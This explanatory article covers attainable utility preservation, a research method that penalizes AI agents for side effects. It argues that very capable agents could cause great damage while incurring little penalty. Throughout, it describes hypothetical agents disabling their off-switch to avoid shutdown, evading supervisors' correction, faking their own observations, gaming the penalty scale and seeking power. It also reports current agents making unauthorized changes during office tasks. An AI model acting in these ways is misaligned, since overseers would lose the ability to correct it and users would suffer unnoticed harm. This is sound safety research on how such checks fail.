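# Saturated attainable utility: why penalties on an AI agent's impact may miss the damage done by very capable agents

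## How a penalty on attainable utility is meant to work

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a family of methods for limiting the unintended effects of an artificial agent, a program or robot that chooses actions to score well on some goal. An AUP agent is rewarded for its assigned task and penalized whenever an action changes how well it could achieve a set of other, unassigned goals. Alexander Turner, a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed the approach in a 2018 forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. It is part of wider research on impact measures, formulas that measure how much an agent changes its surroundings. Researchers have tried AUP mostly on weak agents in small simulated worlds. Whether it would restrain a far more capable agent is open to doubt, because an agent that can achieve almost any goal may still be able to do so no matter what it destroys.

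### Side effects

Most of this work uses the framework of reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes a reward, a formula that scores what happens, and the agent learns to maximize its total score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates how this can go wrong with a robot that must move a box across a room where a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, breaking the vase doesn't lower the robot's score, so the robot will probably knock it over to save a little time. More generally, a reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about all the others.

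A side effect, or collateral damage, is harm done in pursuing a goal that does not require it. Current software agents also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, but 12.8% of those successful runs also included a change the user had not authorized, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when the request concerned only one. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, and the figure falls to 4.1% on unambiguous tasks. The benchmark does not measure how much harm the unauthorized changes did. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files or corrupts data. The user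 may not notice the damage because the task appears to have succeeded.

A designer can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify every such harm the robot might cause, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. The list also grows with the agent's abilities. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes a designer who first forbids killing people, then finds that a stronger system must also be forbidden from imprisoning them or making them unhappy.

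Armstrong and Levinstein proposed to replace the list with a single term. Their agent maximizes U = u − μR, where u is the score for the task, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They measured impact against a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. One of their candidates for R tracks millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, on the theory that no agent could seize great power without disturbing some of them. But they noted that an extremely powerful AI might gain control of the world and set the quantities to whatever values it liked, so the measure has to register the agent's impact before it gains that control.

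*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, splits an ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to treat the environment. Designers find the task part fairly easy to write, but the environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. A penalty on large changes can approximate the environment part because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves. The approximation is rough, since some changes are neutral or welcome.

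### From reward to attainable utility

In this example, a household robot is carrying a parcel to the study. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment: where the robot is, where the parcel is, and whether the vase in the corridor is whole. An *action* is something the robot can do in one time step, such as moving one square or doing nothing. The *reward* is 1 when the parcel reaches the study and 0 at all other times. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every time step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is n steps away is worth 0.99ⁿ now.

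The *optimal value* of a state is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from there if it always chooses the best action. Suppose, for illustration, that the straight route to the study takes four steps and goes through the vase, while the detour around it takes six. The straight route is worth 0.99⁴, about 0.961, and the detour 0.99⁶, about 0.941. An agent that maximizes this reward breaks the vase, even though the difference is small.

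Optimal value also makes sense for goals the robot is not pursuing. Attainable utility is how much of a given goal an agent could expect to achieve from its present situation if it pursued that goal optimally. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner compared it to the additional dollars a person could get within a year by acting optimally, as distinct from the dollars that person already has. A robot that never arranges flowers still has a high attainable utility for flower arranging while the vase is whole. If the vase breaks and the robot cannot get another, that attainable utility drops close to zero.

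### The penalty

A slightly older measure already looked at what an agent could still do. Some earlier methods had checked only whether the agent could get back to its starting state, so they treated breaking one vase the same as breaking a hundred. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) instead averages over all states. For each state, the measure compares how easily the agent can reach it now with how easily the agent could have reached it from the baseline situation, and counts the difference if it is a loss. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty.

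AUP puts goals where relative reachability has states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had the designer supply a finite set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward formula. Leaving out a scaling step, an AUP agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the present state, a is the action under consideration, R(s, a) is the reward for the assigned task, and i indexes the auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for goal i if the agent takes action a now and does its best at goal i from then on. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, so Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the attainable utility if the agent instead does nothing for one step. The formula sums the absolute differences between these two quantities over all the auxiliary goals. The penalty weight λ sets how much that sum counts against the task reward; at λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary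 reward maximizer. Turner and colleagues also divide the sum by a penalty scale so that the result does not depend on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the household robot has two auxiliary goals: having the vase on the dining table and sitting in its charging dock. Suppose also that if it waits for a step, it could have the vase on the table eight steps from now and be in the dock eleven steps from now. Its attainable utilities are then about 0.923 and 0.895. Walking through the vase reduces the first to 0 and, because the dock is now farther away, the second to 0.886, for a total change of about 0.932. A detour step that moves away from both the vase and the dock changes each utility by only about 0.009. With λ = 0.1, the straight route is worth at most 0.87 after the penalty, while the detour is worth about 0.93 even if all six of its steps are penalized that much,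 so the robot takes the detour.

In this example the designer included a goal about the vase, through luck or foresight. Turner and colleagues made the stronger claim that randomly generated auxiliary goals can also work. They assume that the designers have got the reward wrong and will want to correct it later, so the agent needs to remain able to pursue the correct goal, which nobody has managed to write down. Spilled paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor, and damage to a factory machine hinders production of everything the machine could have made. An agent that remains able to achieve many arbitrary goals will therefore often remain able to achieve the right one.

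It is harder to say how often random auxiliary goals protect what people value. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research hosted by Daniel Filan, Turner admitted that in 2019 he had no formal explanation of why they should. His intuitions were that an agent that dies can achieve neither of two unrelated goals, and that one that becomes faster will probably get better at both. Filan objected that the kind of goal must matter, since goals about the position of every molecule in the air would have little to do with what people care about. Turner agreed that the designer still has some choice to make, and suggested writing the auxiliary goals in the same format as the task reward.

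### The inaction baseline

The formula compares each action with doing nothing, and other comparisons lead to odd behavior. One alternative is to compare with the starting state. In a simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent penalized this way takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before it reaches a hungry customer, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten it. A second alternative is to compare with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In another of their simulations, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so after collecting the reward the agent puts the vase back on the belt.

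AUP makes a new comparison at every step, starting from the agent's current state. The agent is therefore penalized once for each change, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing its own work. Because some effects take time to appear, Turner and colleagues also tested a version that simulates the agent taking the action and then waiting for several steps. This version compares the agent's abilities at the end of the wait with those it would have had if it had waited the whole time.

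Doing nothing can cause harm. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction would probably lead to a crash. Resetting the comparison with inaction at every step also discourages some repairs that people would want. On AXRP, Filan raised an example of Krakovna's for which Turner had no clean solution. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, inaction leads to a broken vase, so the robot is penalized for closing the door and saving it.

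### Why gains count as well as losses

Relative reachability counts only losses, but AUP also penalizes gains in attainable utility, even though a robot that becomes better at useful things may seem harmless. Turner and colleagues justified this with the case of an agent about to be switched off. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so under inaction its attainable utility for every goal would fall to roughly zero. If it hides in the factory and stays on, its attainable utility is higher than under inaction. A penalty on losses alone would therefore ignore hiding, while a penalty on the absolute change would be large, provided the comparison looks far enough ahead to include the shutdown.

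The same reasoning applies to money, computing power and control over other people, which help with almost any goal. Agents with very different aims tend to seek the same means, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner contrasted an agent that makes a narrow improvement to the algorithm it needs for its task with one that develops powerful algorithms useful for everything. Only the second improvement raises many attainable utilities, so it incurs a much larger penalty. However, the formula penalizes convenient gains as well as dangerous ones. A robot that clears a blocked doorway to deliver its parcel is also penalized for making every other goal that the open doorway serves easier to achieve.

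### One penalty for two dangers

Losses in attainable utility are supposed to reveal collateral damage, and gains the pursuit of power. AUP was attractive because one formula might curb both without describing human values. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), aims for agents that have limited impact on the world and do not seek power on their own account.

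By the time of the AXRP interview, he had become less hopeful about the method as a safeguard for very advanced systems. He said that even if a setting could reliably limit an AI's impact, competing firms would have a reason to raise the limit, and somebody would raise it too far. He also thought that the greatest loss from such systems would come from an AI taking power from people, and that side effects such as broken vases would matter much less.

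Filan asked Turner why the penalty measures the robot's abilities when the loss from a broken vase is the owner's. *Towards a New Impact Measure* had described the agent's attainable utilities as a proxy for humanity's, which are much harder to formalize. In the interview, Turner added that as long as people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, the robot's abilities set a lower bound on how well people can fare. He granted that the robot's abilities do not always match its owner's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute.

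The proxy works well enough when the robot is about as unable as the household to make up for the loss of a vase. But a very capable agent might still be able to achieve nearly all of every auxiliary goal after the vase is gone. Its attainable utilities would then hardly change, so the penalty would stay small even though the household had lost its vase.

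## A broken vase and an agent that can replace it

The drop in attainable utility when the vase breaks depends on how quickly the agent could replace the vase. The repair time, k, is the number of time steps the agent would need to do so.

Suppose an agent is in a situation s, with the vase whole, and its attainable utility for some auxiliary goal is V(s). It breaks the vase and is now in a different situation, s′. Suppose also that it could get back to s, exactly as it was, in k steps, and that the goal's reward is never negative. One plan open to the agent is to spend k steps on the repair and then pursue the goal from s as well as it could have before. It earns at least zero during the repair. After that it earns V(s), but k steps late, so discounting reduces the amount to γᵏ · V(s). The best plan from s′ must be at least as good as this one:

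V(s′) ≥ γᵏ · V(s)

The agent therefore loses at most a fraction 1 − γᵏ of its former attainable utility for any goal with non-negative rewards, whether or not the goal involves vases.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues used a default discount factor of γ = 0.996. At that value, an agent that needs 250 steps to replace the vase could lose up to 63% of its attainable utility by breaking it. The loss is at most 3.9% if the agent needs ten steps and 0.4% if it needs one, even though the vase is equally broken in each case.

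The change is enough to reverse the decision of the household robot with the parcel, for which γ was 0.99 and λ was 0.1. Suppose the robot could undo its latest move in one step, including breaking the vase. Walking through the vase would then only delay its two auxiliary goals by a step. Its attainable utility for having the vase on the table would drop from 0.923 to 0.914, instead of to 0, and the figure for the charging dock would drop from 0.895 to 0.886. The total change is about 0.018, the same as for a detour step that moves away from both the vase and the dock. Even if all four steps of the straight route caused that much change, the route would be worth about 0.953 after the penalty, while the detour is worth at most 0.941, so the robot goes through the vase.

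It also leaves the pieces on the floor, since a repair would use up a step and earn nothing.

### The published bound

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a version of this result that also covers gains. Their Proposition 1, in Appendix A, concerns two states, s and s′. The agent can get from s to s′ with probability 1 in k₁ steps, and back again in k₂. Then for every goal whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most

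(1 − γᵐ) / (1 − γ), where m is the larger of k₁ and k₂.

The proof considers the worst case, a goal that gives no reward during the journey and the full reward of 1 at every step after it. The return time k₂ limits how much the agent can lose by moving from s to s′, and k₁ limits how much it can gain. The formula equals 1 + γ + … + γᵐ⁻¹, the most reward the agent could miss in m steps of travel. At γ = 0.996, this is 1 for a one-step journey, 9.8 for ten steps and 158 for 250 steps. The highest possible value of any state is 1/(1 − γ), or 250.

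Turner and colleagues presented the proposition as an advantage of AUP, since the method penalizes easily reversed actions only lightly. Their agent could push crates around with little penalty because it could push them back, whereas a penalty on every difference from the starting state would have hampered it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, contains a related corollary headed "Movement penalties are small". If the agent can always move in one step between the results of acting and those of doing nothing, the average difference in value across goals is less than 1.

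A useful robot has to be able to walk about, so some leniency of this kind is necessary. But the proofs depend only on the number of steps between two states, so if crushing a vase and moving a crate each take one step to undo, the same limit applies to both.

The thesis also contains an argument that such leniency is safe. Suppose a supervisor lets the agent act for t steps and then redirects it to the correct goal, whatever that turns out to be. If the agent can still return to its starting state within k steps, its total performance falls short of the best possible by at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ of the gap between the best and worst possible results. For example, if γ = 0.996 and the agent pursues the wrong goal for twenty steps and can return in ten, the shortfall is at most about 11%. On this view, breaking a vase only causes a delay, because the redirected agent will replace it.

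This argument assumes that the supervisor can change the agent's behavior to anything, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* itself calls optimistic. The agent may resist correction or move out of the supervisor's reach. The household gets its vase back only if somebody notices the loss and redirects the robot while they still can.

### Patient agents

A discount factor closer to 1 has much the same effect as a shorter repair time. The sum 1/(1 − γ) is a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent's goals extend, and the largest possible relative loss depends mainly on how long the repair takes compared with that horizon. At γ = 0.996 the horizon is 250 steps, so a ten-step repair takes up 4% of it, close to the exact bound of 3.9%. The following figures, calculated from 1 − γᵏ, give the largest possible relative loss for three discount factors.

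| Repair time | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.996 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 steps | 92% | 63% | 2.5% |
| 10 steps | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 step | 1% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

The trend along each row is an example of a standard result about Markov decision processes, the models of states, actions and rewards that most reinforcement learning theory is based on. The result uses normalized value, which is optimal value multiplied by (1 − γ). If rewards are between 0 and 1, so is normalized value, and we can think of it as a kind of average reward per step.

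A process is *communicating* if the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives the equivalent condition that the process has a finite diameter. The diameter is the expected number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, if the agent travels as fast as it can. In a communicating process, the best long-run average reward, written J*, is the same from every starting state, because an agent that starts in a bad place can travel to a good one, and any reward it loses on the way becomes negligible when averaged over unlimited time.

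Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2019), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes*, give the rate at which the differences between states disappear. For every state s,

|J* − (1 − γ)V(s)| ≤ (1 − γ) · span

where V(s) is optimal value and the span is the long-run advantage, in total reward, of starting in the best state over starting in the worst. The span is never larger than the diameter. As γ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the normalized values of all states converge on J*. If the diameter is ten steps and γ is 0.996, every state is already within 0.04 of it.

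Wei and colleagues need only a weaker condition, that the agent can travel freely among all states except those it is bound to leave for good sooner or later, whatever it does. The states in which a vase is intact could be among these exceptions if the vase is certain to break some day. In the limit, the agent would then incur no penalty for breaking it today, even if nobody could ever replace it.

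Gains in attainable utility disappear along with losses. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, its normalized optimal value averaged over many possible goals. The thesis proves that in a communicating process, power at γ = 1 is equal in all states. Even in other processes, if the agent can stay where it is, it cannot expect any action to increase its power at γ = 1. AUP was supposed to detect power-seeking through gains in attainable utility, but a perfectly patient agent has no such gains on this normalized measure.

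The raw difference in value between two states need not shrink in this way. A one-step repair can reduce discounted reward by up to 1 unit at any γ, which is 1/250 of the maximum at γ = 0.996 and 1/10,000 at γ = 0.9999. The size of the penalty therefore depends on the penalty scale as well as on the agent.

### Why it matters that utilities are bounded

Values can be equal everywhere without being high. In a communicating process, J* might be 0.3 for some goal if even the best routine earns a reward on only three steps in ten. The penalty can also be small because of saturation, which means that attainable utility is near its upper bound for every auxiliary goal whatever the agent does. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, every utility runs from 0 to 1. If an agent could attain a utility of at least 0.99 for a goal both with and without the vase, the two values can differ by at most 0.01,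 even if the agent can't return to its former situation.

The argument fails for a goal with no upper limit. Suppose a goal gives one point for every vase. An agent that could make a billion vases loses half a billion points if it ruins half of its clay, and a more capable agent would lose more. When the goal has an upper limit, all highly capable agents can score close to it, so their actions make little difference to the score they can reach.

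The lower bound on rewards also matters. If a goal subtracts a million points for each step without a vase, the agent loses a million points even when the repair takes one step. The derivation at the start of this section does not apply to this goal because its rewards are negative. If the designer rescales the goal to run from 0 to 1, the agent again loses 1 unit out of a possible 250 for a one-step repair.

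### Three routes to saturation

An agent may be able to recover its attainable utility by *restoring* what it destroyed. If it can bring back the earlier state of the world exactly, a restored vase is as good as one that never broke for every goal that depends on the state. The agent loses only the repair time, provided that the repair is reliable. If the repair succeeds nine times in ten and a failure leaves the agent with nothing, taking one step to repair the vase could reduce attainable utility by up to 10.4% instead of 0.4%.

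*Substitution* leaves the original broken and provides something else that satisfies the goal equally well. If the goal rewards having a vase on the dining table, any vase will do. The more specifically the designer describes the vase in the goal, the fewer substitutes qualify.

Random goals still leave a very capable agent with substitutes, even though Turner and colleagues gave each state its own random reward between 0 and 1 in *Conservative Agency*. According to a lemma in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the most power any agent could have under such goals is the expected value of the highest reward among all the states. An agent reaches that maximum if it can get to any state in one step and stay there. With N states and uniformly random rewards, the maximum is N/(N + 1).

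Suppose a world has 2,000 states, and breaking an irreplaceable vase puts half of them permanently out of reach. The agent can still reach any of the others in one step. Its average normalized attainable utility falls from 2000/2001 to 1000/1001, or from about 0.9995 to 0.9990. The drop is small because, for nearly every random goal, some remaining state is almost as good as the best one the agent lost.

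The agent has a third route when a goal depends on its *observations* and not directly on the world. The utilities in *Towards a New Impact Measure* work this way because they score histories of actions and observations. An agent that controls its own camera feed can score well on a goal about vases by showing itself a picture of one. It can do the same for things that nobody could restore or replace, such as a burnt manuscript.

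Turner foresaw a version of this, which he called "observational wireheading". The agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and displays the observations that the goal rewards. Its attainable utilities then stay constant whatever it does to pursue its main goal. Turner proposed penalizing any action that does not make the main goal more attainable than doing nothing would, which should include building such a device. This helps less against an agent that controls its sensors from the start, because it has no device to build. Turner also expected an agent's ability to produce good observations to depend on its resources, so losing energy or computing power would still reduce its attainable utility, but losing a vase probably would not.

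### A vase and a city

At γ = 0.996, an agent that could rebuild either a vase or a city in one step would have a relative loss of at most 0.4% from destroying either. The bound has no term for the size of what is destroyed.

The older measure that Krakovna and colleagues criticized had a similar fault, because it treated a hundred broken vases like one. If the agent needs k steps to return to the baseline state, the discounted reachability of that state is γᵏ and the penalty is 1 − γᵏ, the same expression as the bound on AUP's relative loss. Every irreversible action receives the maximum penalty of 1. Relative reachability and AUP rank harms by severity for weak agents, but with a very capable agent the penalties for different harms are again nearly the same, this time close to zero.

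In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner listed among AUP's merits that its penalty grows with both the size and the irreversibility of an impact, and remarked that the two turn out to be "one and the same". If so, even razing a city is a small impact for an agent that can quickly reverse anything it does.

Two harms with the same upper limit may still receive different penalties below it. Suppose there are thirty auxiliary goals, of which one involves the vase and twenty involve the city, and each affected goal loses the full 0.4%. The average loss over all thirty is then 0.013% for the vase and 0.27% for the city, twenty times as much. Raising the penalty weight λ would widen the gap between the two penalties, but a single step in the wrong direction can delay all thirty goals by one step, for an average loss of up to 0.4%. A weight large enough to deter the agent from destroying the city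 would deter it at least as strongly from taking that step.

### Where saturation fails

All of this assumes that the agent has some way of recovering its attainable utility, and for several sorts of goal it has none.

The plainest case is a goal about an irreplaceable thing. If a goal rewards the presence of one particular vase, made by the owner's grandmother, and the agent cannot reassemble it, the repair time is infinite and attainable utility for that goal drops to zero, however patient the agent is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* compares an action with doing nothing at γ = 1, and proves that the average difference in normalized value strictly increases if the action permanently removes more of the long-run outcomes that could be best for some goal. As γ approaches 1, the penalty for delays vanishes but the penalty for permanent losses remains. The penalty for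 a permanent loss may be very small, as in the world of 2,000 states, unless the designer has included goals that depend on the specific thing lost. It also depends on the agent being unable to fake the observations.

Deadlines can make a temporary loss permanent. Suppose a goal is met only if there is a vase on the table when guests arrive at step 50. If an agent breaks the vase at step 45 and needs ten steps to replace it, it loses the goal's entire value, while an agent that needs only one step loses nothing, not even the usual 0.4%, because the vase is back before the guests arrive. Delays also matter more over short horizons. Turner's 2018 proposal measured attainable utility over a limited number of steps. If the limit is twenty and a goal gives a reward of 1 for each step with a vase present, without discounting, a ten-step repair reduces the goal's attainable value by half and a one-step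 repair reduces it by 5%.

Repairs also use up scarce resources. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner explained that turning the planet into paperclips has a greater impact than making one paperclip because it would take a long time to undo and the agent would never get the free energy back. Shortening the repair time removes only the first reason. An agent that has burned fuel to mend a vase is not fully back in its former situation, so the derivation needs a correction. If the agent can only return to a situation worth a fraction 1 − δ of the original, its relative loss is at most 1 − γᵏ(1 − δ). For a one-step repair that uses up 5% of what the agent could achieve, this bound is 5.4%, nearly all of it due to the resource. However, the fuel has to be scarce for the agent's purposes. An agent with enough fuel to rebuild the city a thousand times gives up very little by rebuilding it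 once.

*Shutdown* removes every route, because an agent that is off can neither repair anything nor find a substitute. In the experiments in *Conservative Agency*, reaching the task's target ended the episode, and all the auxiliary utilities fell to zero. The penalty divided by the total attainable utility was then 1, and it would be 1 for an agent of any ability. That is 250 times the largest loss from a one-step repair.

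Even so, the penalty can miss an attempt to avoid shutdown if it is calculated only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. After waiting one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so its attainable utility hardly depends on whether it acts now. They calculate that the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996, if the comparison continued until the waiting agent was switched off.

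These exceptions are unevenly distributed. A very capable agent may face a large penalty for actions that affect its own off-switch or energy supply, and almost none for destroying a city it could rebuild.

### Dilution is a different problem

A penalty can also be small because it is an average. The formula in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* divides the total change by the number of auxiliary goals. If there are thirty goals, each measured from 0 to 1, and an action completely ruins one without affecting the others, the average change is at most a thirtieth. Dividing by total attainable utility, as in *Conservative Agency*, gives a similar result when the goals are about equally attainable.

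This dilution affects weak agents as much as strong ones. The attainable utility for the ruined goal has fallen sharply, as anyone checking the thirty figures separately would see. A designer could give that goal more weight or penalize the largest change instead of the average. Neither remedy helps against saturation, because all thirty figures barely change. The two effects can also combine. If one goal in thirty involves the vase and the agent needs ten steps to replace it, the average loss is at most 0.13%.

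Adding more random goals doesn't fix dilution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that as the sample of goals grows, the average over it approaches the average over the distribution the designer draws them from. If about one in thirty goals in that distribution depends on the vase, roughly the same proportion will depend on it in a sample of ten thousand.

Turner and colleagues suspected that dilution is often mild, because destroying something tends to reduce attainable utility for a wide range of goals. Their main agent in the 2020 experiments had only one auxiliary goal, so dilution could not occur. Saturation does not depend on the number of goals. Even with one auxiliary goal, an agent that can undo its damage in one step would lose at most 1 − γ of its attainable utility for that goal.

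## An agent with total control over matter

An agent that could rearrange all matter at will could repair anything almost instantly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed testing safety designs against such an agent a few years before AUP existed. Turner argued in his 2018 post that his method passed this test.

### The Omni Test

The Omni Test is whether an AI design would stay safe if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could directly bring about any outcome. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (last revised in 2016), Yudkowsky argued that a design that would turn destructive in this situation has a bug, even if nobody expects the situation to arise. He compared it to a rocket program that crashes whenever four planets line up. NASA engineers would fix such a fault even if the next alignment were a century away, because they would conclude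 that the program mishandles some more general case.

People are poor at judging how much an advanced agent could do or how quickly, so Yudkowsky did not want a safety argument to depend on such guesses. A plan in which programmers watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button works only if they are fast enough. He preferred an AI that notices its own new abilities and pauses until somebody approves their use. He would still consider putting the hardware in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defense. An AI can pass the test either by using unlimited power well or by detecting that something strange has happened and suspending itself.

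Yudkowsky wrote in *Safe impact measure* that an agent with perfect control over every particle should ideally have no way to greatly influence the future without the impact measure rating its strategy as high impact. But he also required that the measure not raise so many false alarms that no strategy counts as low impact. A measure that counted the particles an action affects would fail this second requirement, because every action affects practically everything. A one-gram weight on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, and a sneeze pulls on atoms in distant galaxies.

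### The formula of 2018

The auxiliary goals in *Towards a New Impact Measure* are all the computable utility functions with values from 0 to 1. In other words, they include every rule that a computer program could use to give such a score to a sequence of actions and observations. An agent that is off scores 0 on all of them. If Qᵤ is the attainable utility for a goal u, the penalty for an action a is

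Penalty(a) = Σᵤ 2^(−ℓ(u)) · |Qᵤ(inaction) − Qᵤ(a)|

where ℓ(u) is the length of the program for u, so goals with shorter programs count for more. The weights add up to no more than 1, which keeps the penalty between 0 and 1.

The agent applies this formula to each action in a plan and makes the comparison with inaction at the end of the plan. Turner also suggested making a second comparison immediately after the action and using the larger penalty. A self-improvement that would fade before the end of the plan therefore still counts toward the penalty.

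Turner included all computable goals so that no useful action could escape the penalty. He proved that if an action changes the attainable utility for the agent's own goal, it also changes it for at least one other goal. The theorem does not give the size of that change. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the discussion of the post that the theorem can fail for a smaller set of goals, even an infinite one. Suppose every goal in the set assigns some value to intact vases and flowerpots, but 0 when all of them are broken. If they are already broken and nobody can mend them, no action receives a penalty. Turner accepted this, though he expected many finite sets to work in practice because power helps with so many goals.

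The agent also needs some standard for how large a penalty is too large. Turner imagined a device that makes a single paperclip with a tiny amount of energy. The *impact unit* is the penalty for using this device, and the agent scores a plan by

u′(plan) = u(plan) − Σₖ Penalty(aₖ) / (N · ImpactUnit)

Here u is the agent's main goal, k runs over the actions in the plan, and N is an impact budget that the designer chooses. The main goal can contribute at most 1, while doing nothing carries no penalty and scores at least 0, so the agent will never take an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1. If N is 10, its whole plan can have no more impact than making ten paperclips. Turner also had the agent carry past penalties forward over a long period, such as a century, so that it could not use its full budget again at every step.

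In one example, an agent can knock over a bucket of paint or enter a closet through a one-way door. Its main goal is to paint a certain square. The four auxiliary goals are that the square is painted, that it is unpainted, that the agent is in the closet and that it is outside. Each has a weight of 1/4, the budget N is 1 and the impact unit is 0.5. Knocking over the bucket paints the square, for a gain of 1, but makes the "unpainted" goal unattainable, for a penalty of 1/4. Dividing the penalty by the impact unit scales it to 1/2, so the action is worth 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Entering the closet rules out painting the square and being outside, for a scaled penalty of 1 and no gain. The agent therefore knocks over the bucket and then does nothing.

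If the agent could also clean up the paint quickly, all four goals would remain attainable after it knocked over the bucket. The penalty would be 0 and the action would be worth the full 1, although the paint would still be on the floor.

The agent recalculates the impact unit at every step. A larger unit makes every other penalty smaller, so the agent could gain by inflating it. To counter this, Turner added a penalty of 1.01 for any action the agent expects to raise the unit. He also suggested taking the smallest nonzero value from fifty similar reference actions, and then the smallest nonzero value ever calculated. Shah replied that about half of all actions would probably raise the unit a little and that the 1.01 penalty would forbid them all, which Turner called a great point.

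### Why the all-powerful agent does nothing

Turner took perfect control over every particle to mean that the agent can change the universe from any configuration to any other without losing this ability. The penalty for making a paperclip is then 0, because the agent can put every atom and every bit of energy back where they were, so the impact unit is 0. The penalty for razing a city is also 0, for the same reason. Dividing that penalty by the impact unit gives 0/0, which is undefined.

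Turner's fallback for this situation is to give every action except doing nothing a penalty of 1.01 when the impact unit is 0. Even if the all-powerful agent achieved its main goal completely, it would score 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, so it does nothing, which scores at least 0.

The fallback also stops an agent that is certain that somebody will switch it off before the period ends, whatever it does. All its attainable utilities are then 0, so its long-term penalties and the impact unit are 0 too. Turner suggested that the agent signal when it enters the fallback mode so that people could take it offline.

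Stopping is a good result by the standard of *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, because the agent has detected an abnormal situation and refuses to act, much as Yudkowsky wanted. The requirements in *Safe impact measure* are harder to satisfy. The fallback does rate every strategy with a large influence as high impact, but it gives the same rating to making one paperclip, so only inaction counts as low impact. Yudkowsky warned about measures that assign uniformly high values to everything, because they cannot single out the dangerous actions.

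The attainable utilities contribute to this result only by producing the zero that activates the fallback. As with the vase and the city, they no longer rank one harm as worse than another. The usual penalty for gaining power does not help either, because the test assumes the agent suddenly receives its power without doing anything to get it.

### A penalty that is always 1.01

Shah's main worry was that an AUP agent might never do anything useful. Turner had listed sixteen properties that a good impact measure should have, such as working for any goal, requiring no knowledge of human values and leaving the agent willing to be switched off. Shah observed that a penalty of 1.01 for every action would satisfy all of them except "natural kind", which requires the measure to rest on a clear and universal concept. An agent with this penalty would always do nothing, so it would be safe but useless.

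This constant penalty is the same as Turner's fallback. An AUP agent with total control over matter therefore behaves exactly like Shah's useless agent.

Turner replied that the constant penalty did fail his list, because natural kind was one of his requirements, but he said he was thinking of adding a requirement about usefulness. Shah objected that one could argue "anything other than inaction has an impact" is a natural concept too, whereas nobody could dispute that an agent that does nothing is useless. In a related exchange, he admitted that a constant penalty arguably fails two more of the requirements, since it does not grow with the size or the irreversibility of an impact. He counted them as satisfied because an agent that never acts will never have a large or irreversible impact.

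The example reflected Shah's more general view that it would be hard for any impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful things. He doubted, for instance, that an AUP agent could design a robot to care for the elderly while keeping its impact low, unless the same settings also allowed some catastrophic plan. He acknowledged that he had not proved any of this. Turner answered that people had been too quick to declare problems with impact measures insoluble. He said he had concentrated on ruling out bad actions and had hardly tried to make AUP less strict, which he expected would not be too difficult.

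Turner later wrote that his list should no longer guide the research, and that Shah's three requirements were about right. The constant penalty shows that it is easy to pass the Omni Test by doing nothing, but not that AUP is useless for ordinary agents, whose impact unit is above zero. Turner had described his result as trivial and unrepresentative of how AUP agents generally behave.

### A solar system of computing matter

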